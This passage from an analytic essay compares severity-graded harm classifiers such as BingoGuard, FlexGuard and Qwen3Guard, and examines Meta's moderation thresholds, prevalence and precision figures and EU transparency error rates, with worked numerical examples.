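| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

WildGuard missed 16.6% of the most severe responses, and BingoGuard missed 3.3%. Their F1 scores were almost identical (86.2 and 86.4) on HarmBench, a public benchmark that does not grade severity. The comparison somewhat favours BingoGuard because its training and test responses came from similar generators. It also does not include false-alarm rates for each severity level.

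*Beyond Hate* (2026) likewise warns that classifiers with similar F1 scores can make very different errors, so it reports the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. A difference of zero is not necessarily a good target, because false alarms can still far outnumber misses. If 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful and both rates are 10%, the classifier makes 10 misses and 990 false alarms.

The ablation in *BingoGuard*, which removes one component at a time, shows little benefit from the severity-grading task, although the abstract credits severity levels with significantly better detection. Removing the task raised average F1 on public benchmarks from 84.1 to 84.5 and lowered detection on the graded test from 79.2% to 78.9%. Improving the data helped more. Yin and colleagues replaced easier responses in the training set with ones that an early version of the classifier had wrongly passed as safe,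 searching from level 4 down to level 2. This raised F1 from 82.1 to 84.1 and detection from 75.9% to 79.2%. Better-chosen data also accounted for most of the gain in the aircraft experiments.

The training data for the safe-or-unsafe decision excluded level 1 responses. Including them improved results on the paper's own test but worsened results on other benchmarks, probably because other policies treat such responses as safe.

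### A probability of harm is not a severity score

Yin and colleagues also found that a classifier's probability of "unsafe" only weakly tracks severity, so the probability does not measure severity. They describe the classifiers as overconfident about mild cases, but this finding doesn't show whether the classifiers are calibrated. If 95% of posts like a certain mild insult break the rules, a calibrated classifier should give that insult a probability of 0.95.

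*Beyond the Flag* (2026) found the same difficulty with OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for self-harm from 0 to 1. The study used cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to sort text about suicide into four levels, from indirect indicators to attempts. The scores for adjacent levels overlapped, so no fixed cut-offs could separate them cleanly.

A classifier can learn to predict severity directly. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to output a severity score from 0 to 100. A platform can then flag text that scores at least 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. They report that the model was more accurate than existing classifiers and more stable when the policy changed. For Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained on broader safety labels, F1 on user prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one,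 even with a threshold tuned separately for each.

Part of that drop probably comes from the test itself. Half of the items are benign and the rest are split equally among four severity levels, so 50% of the items count as unsafe under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate under both policies would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict policy and 0.82 under the loose one.

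FlexGuard's training does not penalise severe misses more heavily either. Its last stage uses a reward that falls by

4 × |predicted score − target score| / E,

where E is the target score or 100 minus the target score, whichever is larger. Rating a grave item 60 instead of 90 reduces the reward by 1.33, and so does rating a harmless item 40 instead of 10. Rating a middling item 20 instead of 50 reduces it by 2.4. The same 30-point error therefore matters less for a grave item than for a middling one.

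Ding and colleagues call the score calibrated because they adjusted the training scores to agree with existing safe and unsafe labels. The score is not calibrated to observed frequencies, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of any particular outcome. A platform can use it to rank posts but not to calculate expected costs.

*LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small multilingual classifier that keeps probability and severity apart. For types of harm with two severity levels, it outputs p₁, the probability that a text reaches at least level 1, and p₂, the probability that it reaches level 2. Its developers trained all the outputs with equally weighted cross-entropy. If the outputs are calibrated and the two levels have costs c₁ and c₂, the expected cost of leaving a text up is

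c₁ × (p₁ − p₂) + c₂ × p₂.

The platform can change either cost without retraining, as with the separate severity output described earlier.

The training mix can also move the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the proportion of safe examples relative to a balanced training set made the classifier more permissive, and some borderline cases changed from unsafe to safe. This matches theory, which predicts that an ideal model trained on two safe examples for every unsafe one will output a 0.5 probability of unsafe where a model trained on the balanced set would output 0.67.

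The Qwen Team used this effect to create a third label. They trained two models on different data mixes and marked the examples on which the models disagreed as "controversial". This label identifies borderline cases, although the team describes it as a level of severity. For example, an ambiguous death threat could be labeled "controversial" while a plain, mild insult is labeled "unsafe".

Users of Qwen3Guard can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on whose labels they accept. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest model had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on OpenAI's moderation data it had 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A severity weight tuned to match one benchmark's policy could therefore make the classifier worse under another.

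None of these projects reports comparing the same classifier trained with and without severity weights in the loss at equal false-alarm rates. They support grading severity in the labels and testing each grade separately, but provide little evidence about weighted losses.

### Ranking the review queue

Platforms seldom disclose how they train their classifiers, so their documents mostly cover thresholds and review queues. Meta ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break the rules. It defines severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, which mixes the size of the harm with its probability. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* gives posts about terrorism and suicide as examples of what reviewers should see first.

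Meta does not explain how it combines the three factors. Multiplying them would give the expected harm, as in this invented example.

| Post | Probability of a violation | Severity per view | Expected further views | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 50,000 | 15,000 |

Reviewers should see C first, then B, then A. But with a removal threshold of 0.9, A is the only post the platform would remove automatically. The queue and the removal system need different rankings, and a platform can produce both if it stores probability, severity and reach separately. Storing them separately also makes disagreements about severity easier to handle. For example, B moves ahead of C only if its severity exceeds 50, so someone who rates B's severity at 5 and someone who rates it at 40 would both put C first.

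The queue also affects which posts Meta's systems learn from, because Meta trains them on reviewers' decisions. These posts include more severe and fast-spreading ones than a random sample would. If the ranking uses only information the classifier also has, this selection should leave an ideal model's probabilities unchanged, as the weights in Tailored Bayes did. A limited model would become more accurate on severe posts and less accurate on others. But if the ranking also uses information the classifier lacks, such as user reports, the classifier could learn probabilities that are too high for posts nobody reports.

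### Meta's change of thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company did this by raising the thresholds of automated systems, requiring several layers of review before some removals, and switching off error-prone systems while it worked on them. Meta also improved some classifiers by giving them additional signals. In these changes, severity mainly affected where Meta searched and how much certainty it required.

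Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter, they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Some of the reduction in mistakes probably came from removing less content, since halving removals at the same precision also halves the number of mistaken removals. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Actions against hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that mistakes fell partly because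 Meta was looking for fewer violations, and not necessarily because the platform had become safer.

Precision figures are therefore more informative than counts of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first global figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision between 80% and 90%, so precision has probably improved, although the figures may not cover the same removals. Such an improvement would not be evidence of a better model, because raising a threshold usually increases precision even if the classifier is no better at telling violations from harmless posts.

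The downside of stricter thresholds should appear in prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributes this rise to a spike in sharing. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more. The table combines Meta's figures, including those in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

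| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Meta attributes a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It then took steps to limit the rise, including clearer enforcement guidance. This is unusually direct evidence of the trade-off between misses and false alarms on a working platform.

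The size of the effect is unclear, however. Prevalence roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, but labelling changes make the earlier and later figures hard to compare. In March 2026 Meta also said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. Detection can improve as well. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta had no comparison group on the old thresholds, so nobody can separate the effect of the new thresholds from that of the other changes.

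### Published error rates leave out severity

Meta's precision figure counts every wrongful removal equally. According to Meta's *Precision*, reviewers check samples of content that the company has acted on, so the figure doesn't account for violations that Meta missed. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes calculating the total number of wrongful removals by measuring precision separately for each kind of harm, multiplying each error rate by the corresponding number of removals, and adding up the results.

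The most common kind of removal dominates such totals. Suppose a platform makes 300 million spam removals at 95% precision and 8 million removals for violence and incitement at 70% precision. It has wrongly removed 15 million posts as spam and 2.4 million as violence and incitement, and its overall precision is 94%. Halving the spam errors would raise overall precision far more than eliminating every wrongful removal for violence and incitement. A risk-aware metric would need a severity for each kind of wrongful removal, since deleting a news report about a war may do more harm than deleting an advertisement.

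The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish error rates for automated moderation. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed the first reports to use a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives some of the rates they collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
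|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 |
| Instagram | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.730 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

A recall of 0.0015 means YouTube's automated systems caught about 1 violation in 670. If YouTube's three figures all describe the same posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, and a system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy. Accuracy is therefore almost useless here. The gap between YouTube's recall and TikTok's may reflect different definitions as much as different performance.

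The rules require these rates overall and for each official EU language, but not for each kind of harm. The European Commission notes that the new format lets people compare the number of moderation decisions in areas such as cyber violence, the protection of minors and scams. These counts do not show how many violations a platform missed. Facebook's overall recall of 0.52 would be much less worrying if most of the missed violations were spam rather than threats, but the published rates do not show which they were.

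Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, add in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the law neither defines accuracy nor requires platforms to set a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions upheld on appeal, then raise that share by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues propose a check based on records platforms already have. Each successful appeal is normally a mistake the platform has admitted, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals.

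Suppose a platform makes a million removals, aims for an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If all those reversals were justified, its error rate is at least 4.7%. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were wrong. This check requires no assumption about who appeals, but it can only show that a platform missed its target, not that it met it. A similar check for posts wrongly left up uses those that the platform later removed after a user report.

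Agarwal and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real records, but many exist. They cite European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The checks apply to one policy area at a time, so a platform would need separate targets for terrorism and spam, for example. Publishing a precision target and a recall target for each area would give outsiders a rough idea of how the platform weighs missed violations against wrongful removals in that area.
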